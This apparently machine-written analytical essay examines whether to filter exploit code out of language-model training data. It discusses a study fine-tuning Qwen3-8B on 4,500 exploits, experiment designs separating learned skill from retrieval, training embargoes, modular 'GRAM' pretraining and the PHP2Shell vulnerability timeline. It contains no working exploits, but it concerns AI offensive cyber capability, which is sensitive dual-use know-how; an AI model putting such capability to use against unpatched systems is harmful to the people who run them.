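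The scores are also hard to compare from one release to the next. *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理* (三村, 2026), a Japanese summary of the Opus 5.5 results, lists CyScenarioBench scores of 67.6% for Opus 5.5, 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 53.0% for Opus 5. Opus 5 had scored 33.7% in July. The model was the same, so Anthropic had probably changed the set of challenges or the way it ran them.

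Anthropic now relies on other protections for Opus 5.5. According to 三村, it redirects many sensitive security requests from ordinary users to the weaker Opus 4.8.

### Training a small model on 4,500 exploits

Training a model on exploits and testing it on flaws it has not seen is a more direct way to find out what exploits teach. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this at the technology company Cisco and reported it in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*. They started with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion weights, and a collection of more than 4,500 CVEs with exploits from Exploit-DB.

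Much of the original exploit code was incomplete or badly organised, so the researchers had a stronger model rewrite it and add a chain of reasoning to each example. The average example contained about 2,200 tokens of information about the flaw, 5,400 tokens of reasoning and 1,400 tokens of finished output. They trained the small model for ten passes over the collection.

The test used 68 CVEs that the researchers had kept out of this training. Of these, 46 let an attacker run code remotely, and 22 were path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the permitted directories. For each flaw, the model received a description and advisories and wrote a PoC. GPT-5.2 compared the PoC with the published exploit and scored it out of 26.

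| Model | Remote code execution, of 26 | Path traversal, of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before the training | 6.58 | 13.53 |
| Qwen3-8B after the training | 9.38 | 10.18 |

The gain carried over to unseen remote code execution flaws, where the score rose by 43%, but not to unseen path traversal flaws, where it fell by 25%. Path traversal flaws were the third most common type in the training data, so a lack of examples does not explain the fall. Chen and colleagues suggest that path traversal attacks follow simple patterns that a model can memorize, whereas remote code execution depends more on reasoning through several steps. They did not test this explanation. If it is correct, the training improved the kind of skill that matters most for new exploits.

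The improvement looks less impressive in detail. Nearly a third of the gain came from avoiding damage to the test system and another tenth from better documentation, neither of which makes an attack more likely to work. The score for targeting the right flaw in the right way rose only from 0.77 to 1.03 out of 5. The researchers never ran the PoCs, so higher scores may partly reflect that the model had learned to imitate the style of the published exploits that GPT-5.2 used for comparison.

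The small model learned from the stronger model's reasoning as well as from the exploits, and imitating careful reasoning about any technical subject might also have improved it. Its pretraining data may also have included many public exploits, in which case the experiment measured the value of training on them again in a cleaner form.

Using a larger model raised the score more than the extra training did. Qwen3-30B, from the same family, scored 10.44 on remote code execution without any of this training, and the 235-billion-weight version scored 12.21. This agrees with the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, in which a better general model made up for the lack of special training.

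The study also did not give the untrained model similar exploits retrieved from the collection, so it can't show whether training taught the model anything that searching the collection would not have supplied.

### A two-by-two experiment

*Deep Ignorance* uses matched filtered and unfiltered models, each tested with and without retrieval. This design could separate a learned skill from remembered facts. For exploit building, the test would also have to distinguish flaws that have a public exploit from flaws that don't.

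The filter's value against attackers who can search depends on how much more often an unfiltered model succeeds than a filtered one when both have retrieval. The table gives invented success rates for two possible outcomes. In the first, training on exploits teaches only facts about particular flaws. In the second, it also teaches a general skill.

| What training supplies | Flaws tested | Unfiltered, no retrieval | Filtered, no retrieval | Unfiltered, with retrieval | Filtered, with retrieval | Remaining gap, in points |
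|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | With a public exploit | 50% | 30% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Facts only | Without one | 30% | 30% | 32% | 32% | 0 |
| Facts and skill | With a public exploit | 50% | 20% | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Facts and skill | Without one | 30% | 12% | 32% | 16% | 16 |

If training on exploits supplies only facts, retrieval replaces everything the filter removed. If it also teaches the skill of building exploits, retrieval reduces the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from 30 points to 10 on flaws that have a public exploit. On other flaws, it reduces the gap only from 18 points to 16, because retrieving similar exploits is a poor substitute for knowing how to build one. A researcher who tested only flaws with public exploits would therefore underestimate how much the filter limits a model's ability to exploit new flaws.

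The researchers could run the experiment on known vulnerabilities, without waiting for new ones. Before training, they would choose the test flaws at random from an existing collection and remove all material about them from both models' data. The unfiltered model would still learn from thousands of other exploits. Comparing the two models would avoid the main weakness of comparisons based on knowledge cutoffs, in which the model has trained on older exploits whichever flaw it is tested on. The researchers would have to search for copies, advisories and patches under other names, since any of these could reveal the answer.

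The two models would also have to match in every other respect. If the filter removed a billion tokens, the researchers should replace them with a billion tokens of ordinary programming text. Both models would then need the same later training, including the same practice tasks. Two models trained in the same way can still differ somewhat by chance, so comparing several pairs would be much more reliable than comparing one.

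In the retrieval test, both models should search the same offline library of exploits and tutorials. Giving them the most useful page would test only whether they can read it, but an attacker's model may also have to know what to search for. A filtered model that has never learned the name of a technique might not look for it. The library should leave out exploits for any flaw meant to be tested without one, and a program should check each resulting exploit by running it against the target.

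The version of ExploitGym in the Opus 5 card has 869 tasks, which is enough for such a test. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a drop in success from 30% to 20% would take about 290 tasks with each model. Detecting whether retrieval shrinks a gap by 10 points would take roughly twice as many in each of the four conditions. Training capable models from scratch would be harder than finding enough tasks.

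An experiment that needs less compute could start from one finished model and train two copies further, one on exploits and the other on an equal amount of ordinary code. If the first copy became better than the second at exploiting unseen flaws, even when both could search the exploits, that would be good evidence for a skill that retrieval can't supply. If it didn't, the result would be ambiguous, because the original model might already have learned the skill from exploits in its training data.

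Either experiment could include practice as a third factor to separate its effect from that of reading. The Kimi K3.1 Pro results can't separate the two. Researchers could let half of the filtered models practice on exploit-building tasks and see whether they caught up with the unfiltered models. If they did, filtering would offer less protection for open-weight models, because a well-funded attacker could supply the practice by letting the model attack copies of real software and rewarding the attempts that worked.

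## Should a filter cover only novel or unpublished techniques?

A filter limited to unpublished techniques would find little to remove, because web text contains very few of them. Recent public exploits are a more practical target, but attackers can use a new exploit for about two months before any model trained on it comes out. A rule against training on unpublished flaws makes the most sense for material AI companies hold themselves, such as flaws their own models have found.

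### How available the material already is

A filter's value depends on who else has the material. The table sorts offensive material into four groups.

| Material | Examples | Who else has it | What a filter would withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long public and packaged | Metasploit modules and Exploit-DB entries for old flaws | Anyone, including a model with an offline copy | The model's memory of it, and perhaps some general skill |
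| Public but obscure | Write-ups on little-read blogs, recorded talks, forgotten code | Anyone who knows to look, which mostly means specialists | The model's memory of it, including the fact that it exists |
| Recent | Exploits published while many systems still lack the patch | Anyone with a search tool, often within days | Nothing at first, because no released model has trained on it; later, the memory |
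| Unpublished | Private bug reports, commercial exploits, undisclosed flaws found by AI | The finder, the software's maker, paying customers and sometimes attackers | Something most attackers can't get elsewhere |

If an old exploit comes with Metasploit, an attacker can supply it to a filtered model in seconds. The main reason to remove such exploits is that a model might learn a general skill from training on thousands of them.

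Obscure material is a harder case. People can't search for a technique they have never heard of, so a model that has memorized a little-read write-up could give an attacker one they would not have found. But models are least likely to memorize text that appears only once or twice in their training data.

A filter for obscure material would also be difficult to build, because a classifier can judge what a document contains but not how widely known that content is. A developer could count copies across the web as a rough guide, but a rare document may describe a well-known technique in different words.

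### The case for a narrow filter

Attackers can easily replace a public exploit, but most have no substitute for an unpublished one, so a model that had memorized an unpublished exploit could be valuable to them. Filtering it out of the training data would do defenders little harm, because hardly any of them know about it and their daily work doesn't depend on it.

De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, applies similar reasoning to regulation, arguing that governments should control specific dangerous capabilities, such as reliably producing exploits for critical flaws, instead of whole models. De Gregorio also argues that restrictions should be exceptional and proportionate. This is a good principle, but it doesn't identify which documents to remove, because a narrow capability can come from a very broad body of text, including ordinary code.

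### What broader removal would cost defenders

A narrow filter would leave common knowledge of attacks in the model, and defenders use that knowledge. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that defenders need AI agents that can attack. Sophisticated attacks used to take so much skilled labour that criminals concentrated on valuable targets or used generic tools. Agents can tailor attacks to thousands of neglected systems, and criminals can profit even if most attempts fail. Zhuo and colleagues think human testers can't check that many systems, so defenders will need attacking agents to learn which flaws criminals could actually exploit.

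They also doubt that filtering would stop attackers, because agents can reason their way to new attacks and look up what they don't know. A filter has to catch nearly everything, because an attacker needs to succeed only occasionally.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that filtering would harm defenders but do not measure the harm. Their two arguments also weaken each other. If removing exploits barely reduces a model's ability to attack, it should barely reduce a model's usefulness to defenders either. Defenders could plausibly lose more than attackers, because they need specific knowledge of known attacks to recognise them, whereas attackers can use any method that works. But only a test of filtered and unfiltered models on defensive tasks could show how much defenders would lose.

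The history of PHP2Shell shows why defenders need to understand exploitation. In 2024, the security company Quarkslab audited the core of PHP. Mihail Kirov, one of the five auditors, describes the audit in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*. The auditors found two problems in the part of PHP that later produced PHP2Shell. They could reliably crash the program and suspected something worse, but they had limited time, so they reported a way to take a service offline.

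Kirov has since repeated the test on the 2024 software. A slightly different input, on a server set-up outside the audit's scope, would have exposed the serious version of the flaw. Kirov thinks the auditors worked carefully enough but lacked the instincts of an exploit developer.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that PHP's security team considered several fixes, but each would have broken existing software, created new ways to crash it, or forced changes on many outside developers. The team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on one. It also knew of no way to use the problem to run code on a server, which made a fix seem less urgent. If the team had had a working exploit, it might have fixed the problem much sooner.

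The team now uses AI to check incoming reports and group those with the same cause. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, it published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. An AI that knew little about exploits might be worse at picking out reports of dangerous vulnerabilities.

Defenders, like attackers, could use retrieval to give a filtered assistant the missing exploits. The better retrieval works, the less a broad filter would hinder either group. The filter would favour defenders only if they could use an unfiltered model and attackers could not.

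### Where unpublished material could enter training

A web crawl can't collect unpublished techniques. In its public report, Quarkslab replaced the pages on the two PHP findings with a single line promising details after the fix. The more serious finding received a CVE number in 2024, but its record was still unpublished when the patches came out. Zhuo and colleagues point out that detailed data on complex real attacks is also scarce, because releasing it raises ethical problems.

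A crawl could pick up information about a flaw that is officially still secret, because private details sometimes leak onto forums and developers often publish a patch before they announce the flaw it fixes. A filter could not easily remove such patches, which look like ordinary code changes.

AI companies have much more unpublished material of their own. OpenAI, for example, reported the PHP problem to its maintainers on 11 August, ten weeks before the patches. Some companies also train on users' conversations, and a security engineer might paste a private bug report into one. A model that practises attacks during training may also produce techniques that nobody has published. Zhuo and colleagues want developers to collect detailed records of attacks on isolated practice networks and train agents on them, which would add to this unpublished material.

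A narrow rule covering a company's internal bug reports is the most practical. The company knows where these reports came from, so it doesn't need a classifier to recognise them. It could keep each report out of training until the software's maker has released a patch and users have had time to install it. Outside defenders would lose almost nothing, because they never had the reports.

### A secret that three teams found again

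Keeping a flaw out of training data doesn't prevent a model from finding it. Firms with early access to Claude Mythos Preview disclosed many more vulnerabilities than before. PHP2Shell shows how such discoveries can expose what had been kept secret for years.

The security company Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 in a programme funded by OpenAI. On 11 August, it reported a way to run code on PHP servers that had the same root cause as the 2024 problem. OpenAI independently reported that cause on the same day, and Google's security company Wiz did so on 24 August. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz used that model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own. The models could not have learned the details of the 2024 findings from the public web, because they had never appeared there.

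The models had human help. Calif said that it used only generally available models, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than which model it used. The PHP Foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with showing how serious the problem was. Evidently, a capable model can miss a flaw or underestimate its importance without the right guidance.

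Calif's remark about history also points to a weakness of narrow filters, which would leave material about old, well-known flaws in the training data. If those flaws help people find new ones, they may help models too. But Calif was describing its researchers' knowledge, so its experience doesn't show what a model gains from training on such material.

Secrecy did delay attacks. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's security team on the earliest known attempt, which came about two years after the audit. But it also kept hosting companies from protecting their servers, and secrecy became much riskier once AI made the flaw easier to find.

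### Two months between training and release

Claude Opus 5 had a knowledge cutoff in May 2026 and came out in late July. The newest exploits in its training data were therefore 8 to 12 weeks old at release, depending on when in May the data ended. Attackers can move much faster, because exploit code for a new flaw often appears on GitHub within a day.

The table gives the same comparison for PHP2Shell. The last row assumes a model with the same gap as Opus 5, measured from the end of the month.

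| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the problem |
| 17 October | First known attempt to exploit it |
| 20 October | The two CVE numbers leak |
| 21 October | PHP releases patches, and PoCs circulate |
| 24 October | Attackers run commands on decoy servers |
| 26 October | CISA lists both flaws as exploited |
| 29 October | Deadline for US civilian agencies to fix them |
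| About 23 December | Earliest release of a model trained on data up to the end of October |

Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, explains that the companies had kept the problem quiet because models can quickly produce exploits for new flaws. They planned to disclose it and release the patches at the same time. Pearlman (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, lists three leaks that spoiled the plan: the CVE numbers appeared on forums, Calif accidentally published a video of its working attack, and the software supplier Chainguard released repaired versions about six hours early. Chainguard said it had already seen attempted attacks. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies had also seen attempts before the patches came out.

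The best evidence of a successful attack comes from decoy servers run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity. In *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*, Constantin (2026) reports that attackers ran 35 commands on these servers on 24 October, three days after the patches. Karimi warned that the decoys were set up in a way that made the attack easier, so the result doesn't show how often it would work elsewhere. The security company Dream separately claimed that attackers had used PHP2Shell in a longer attack and taken full control of 25 servers, some linked to the US government.

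The feared wave of break-ins had not appeared by late October, judging by the SC Media UK headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Public code and enormous publicity were evidently not enough to make mass attacks easy, although emergency patching may also have prevented many.

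Choices about training data could not have affected these first weeks, because every model in use in October had been trained before the PoCs came out. An attacker who wanted a model's help had to supply the PoC or the patch.

Training data could matter later, because many systems remain unpatched for months. Arghire noted in October that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP. Repairs can also be incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's November fixes included one for an incomplete PHP2Shell repair, so a server that had received only the October update was still at risk. If a model released in December could reproduce the exploit, the code would still work against some servers, but attackers would already have had it for two months.

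### An embargo on recent exploits

A developer could embargo new exploits by keeping them out of training data for a fixed period after publication. The gap between a model's training cutoff and its release already creates a delay of about two months, and an embargo would lengthen it.

The estimate cited by Jacobs and colleagues, that a typical company fixes about 15% of its open vulnerabilities in a month, gives a rough idea of how long an embargo would have to be. If that rate applied to each flaw and never changed, the share of systems still vulnerable after t months would be:

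share = 0.85^t

The table applies this formula to a model released two months after its cutoff.

| Embargo before the cutoff | Age of the newest exploit at release | Systems still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | 72% |
| 3 months | 5 months | 44% |
| 6 months | 8 months | 27% |
| 12 months | 14 months | 10% |

These figures are only a guide, because companies fix urgent flaws faster than the average and some old devices never get a patch. They also describe the day the model is released, and the share will fall further while it is in use. But they suggest that an embargo of a few weeks would achieve little, and that one of six months to a year would cover most of the period when an exploit is useful.

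An embargo is easier to apply than a filter for "novel" techniques, which depends on someone's judgement of what is novel. CVE records have publication dates, and many exploits include the number of the CVE they target. The developer can also include the exploits in a later model, after most systems have been patched, so defenders lose the material only temporarily.

An embargo on new exploits would be hard to enforce because people copy exploits to other sites without dates or CVE numbers. The developer would also have to apply the embargo to every phase of training, because later phases often use newer text, as they did for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. An embargo that covered only pretraining would miss the newest exploits.

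An embargo also has no effect on retrieval. An attacker with web access can find a recent exploit more easily than an old or obscure one, because security companies and journalists have just written about it. An embargo would most hinder attackers who run an open-weight model offline, or who don't know which flaw their target has and hope the model will recognise it. An embargo takes little enough effort to be worth testing, but it would probably prevent few attacks by people who can search the web.

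### Withholding techniques at the source

Researchers could also stop publishing their best work. This would keep it out of every model's training data and out of search results, which no training filter can do. IBM's Patrick Fussell expects advanced techniques and tools for unpatched flaws to gradually move into private chat groups, where members trust each other not to let AI companies collect them, while basic teaching material stays public. Fussell already sees speakers leaving code out of conference talks and developers giving new tools only to people they know.

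Fussell expects techniques to keep working longer if fewer people know them, and expects skilled professionals to regain some of their lead over amateurs. Defenders who belong to the private groups would hear about attacks earlier and in more detail. Newcomers would find it harder to learn, and companies that write detection rules from public research would have to pay for partnerships or do without.

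A technique that keeps working may not be good for defenders as a whole. A penetration tester may be pleased to have a method that security products don't recognise, but the products' customers remain exposed to anyone else who discovers it. PHP2Shell had this problem on a large scale. Its details were private for two years, so the people running PHP servers couldn't act on the danger.

Fussell offers examples and professional judgement, not measurements. The number of public exploits is growing. This doesn't refute the prediction, because AI-generated PoCs could be hiding a decline in the best human work, but it does mean attackers are not running short of public code.

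Several teams using ordinary commercial models can now find the same flaw within two weeks of each other. This also makes permanent secrecy harder to justify, so withholding makes most sense as a delay.

### Restricting data by level of danger

Some biologists have proposed sorting biological data by how dangerous it would be in an AI model's training set. Most data would stay open, and only approved researchers could use the most dangerous kinds, such as new measurements of which genetic changes make a virus spread more easily. The people who produce the data would apply this narrow filter before an AI developer collects it.

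The approach suits biology because such measurements require laboratories, money and time. Funders and journals can set conditions, and someone without access can't easily repeat the work. But anyone with a computer can write an exploit and test it within minutes, and thousands of people publish them without a grant or a journal. New access rules also couldn't put existing archives out of reach, because too many copies exist.

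Restricted access could still work for exploits that are not yet public. Software makers, security companies and AI developers already share undisclosed flaws in small groups, and they could agree not to train models on these flaws before disclosure. But each new member makes a leak more likely. Many people had to know about the fix for PHP2Shell because it involved about 200 files and more than 10,000 lines of new code, and the secret came out just before the planned release.

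### Separate models and removable modules

A developer could avoid choosing between a broad and a narrow filter by giving most users a broadly filtered model and approved defenders a model that has the missing knowledge. Kyle O'Brien has proposed this for dual-use biology. The developer would train one model on filtered data, then train a copy further on the removed documents. More than 99% of users would get the filtered model, and registered specialists would get the other.

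Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a way to get both versions from one training run. A language model processes text through a series of layers. Their method, called GRAM, adds small extra modules to each layer, one for every restricted subject. For an input x, the output of the altered part of a layer is:

output = core(x) + m₁A₁(x) + m₂A₂(x) + m₃A₃(x) + m₄A₄(x)

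The core is always active. Each A is the module for one subject, and each m is 1 if the developer has switched that module on and 0 if not. The cybersecurity module learns from all the training text about cybersecurity, while the rest of the network learns from only some of it. Much of the specialised knowledge therefore ends up in the module, and the developer can remove it by switching the module off.

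Roland and colleagues measured the remaining knowledge by comparing each model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 0.6 on a subject means the model predicts text about it only as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a preliminary test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.77 on removed topics, about the same as true data filtering (0.78). After brief retraining on those topics, the scores rose to 0.86 and 0.87. The score for a method meant to erase knowledge from a finished model rose from 0.84 to 0.98, so its effect almost disappeared.

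The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and did include cybersecurity, along with virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. On average, GRAM again came close to data filtering, and it used about a fifth of the compute needed to train five separately filtered models. Training further copies of a filtered model, as O'Brien suggests, also came close, but the developer then has to run several models.

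GRAM had a clear advantage when many documents lacked labels. With only half the data labelled, it scored 0.60 on removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower is better). Exploit data would probably be poorly labelled, so this advantage could matter there.

The experiment tested cybersecurity only by measuring how well a model predicted academic papers on security, networks and operating systems, using about 40 million tokens of such papers. No model tried to exploit anything or received the missing text through retrieval. The core training data also included a large collection of public source code, which may have contained exploits. The results therefore show that a developer can separate security papers from other text, but not that switching off a module would stop a model from attacking software.

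Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a restricted skill may be impossible to separate cleanly from a permitted one when the two overlap, as exploit writing and programming do. They tested models of up to 5 billion weights. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, which is encouraging, but they don't know whether the trend continues in the largest models or holds after post-training.

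Roland and colleagues' retraining test was also mild, with about 500,000 tokens on each removed subject. The 4,500 rewritten exploits in the Cisco experiment came to about 6 million tokens, even without the added reasoning. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model without its cybersecurity module could easily retrain it on more text than the test used. A thief who stole all the weights from a company that hosts its model would get the module too.

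Both approaches require someone to decide who counts as a defender. O'Brien's plan assumes that few people need the dangerous biological knowledge, but every organisation that runs software may have to test that software. Companies could verify customers' identities and follow Zhuo and colleagues' proposal to confine the strongest attacking agents to isolated copies of real systems and record everything the agents do. That would suit a company testing its own product before release, but not a small hosting firm that needs to check a live server the night a patch comes out.

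OpenAI already gives selected open-source projects access to restricted security models, and it has committed $1 billion to subsidising access for defenders with few resources. These programmes make it more practical to filter the general model, because defenders can use the restricted ones instead. But Calif found PHP2Shell with models that anyone could buy. Unless a filter made those models much worse at this work, attackers would not need the restricted version.
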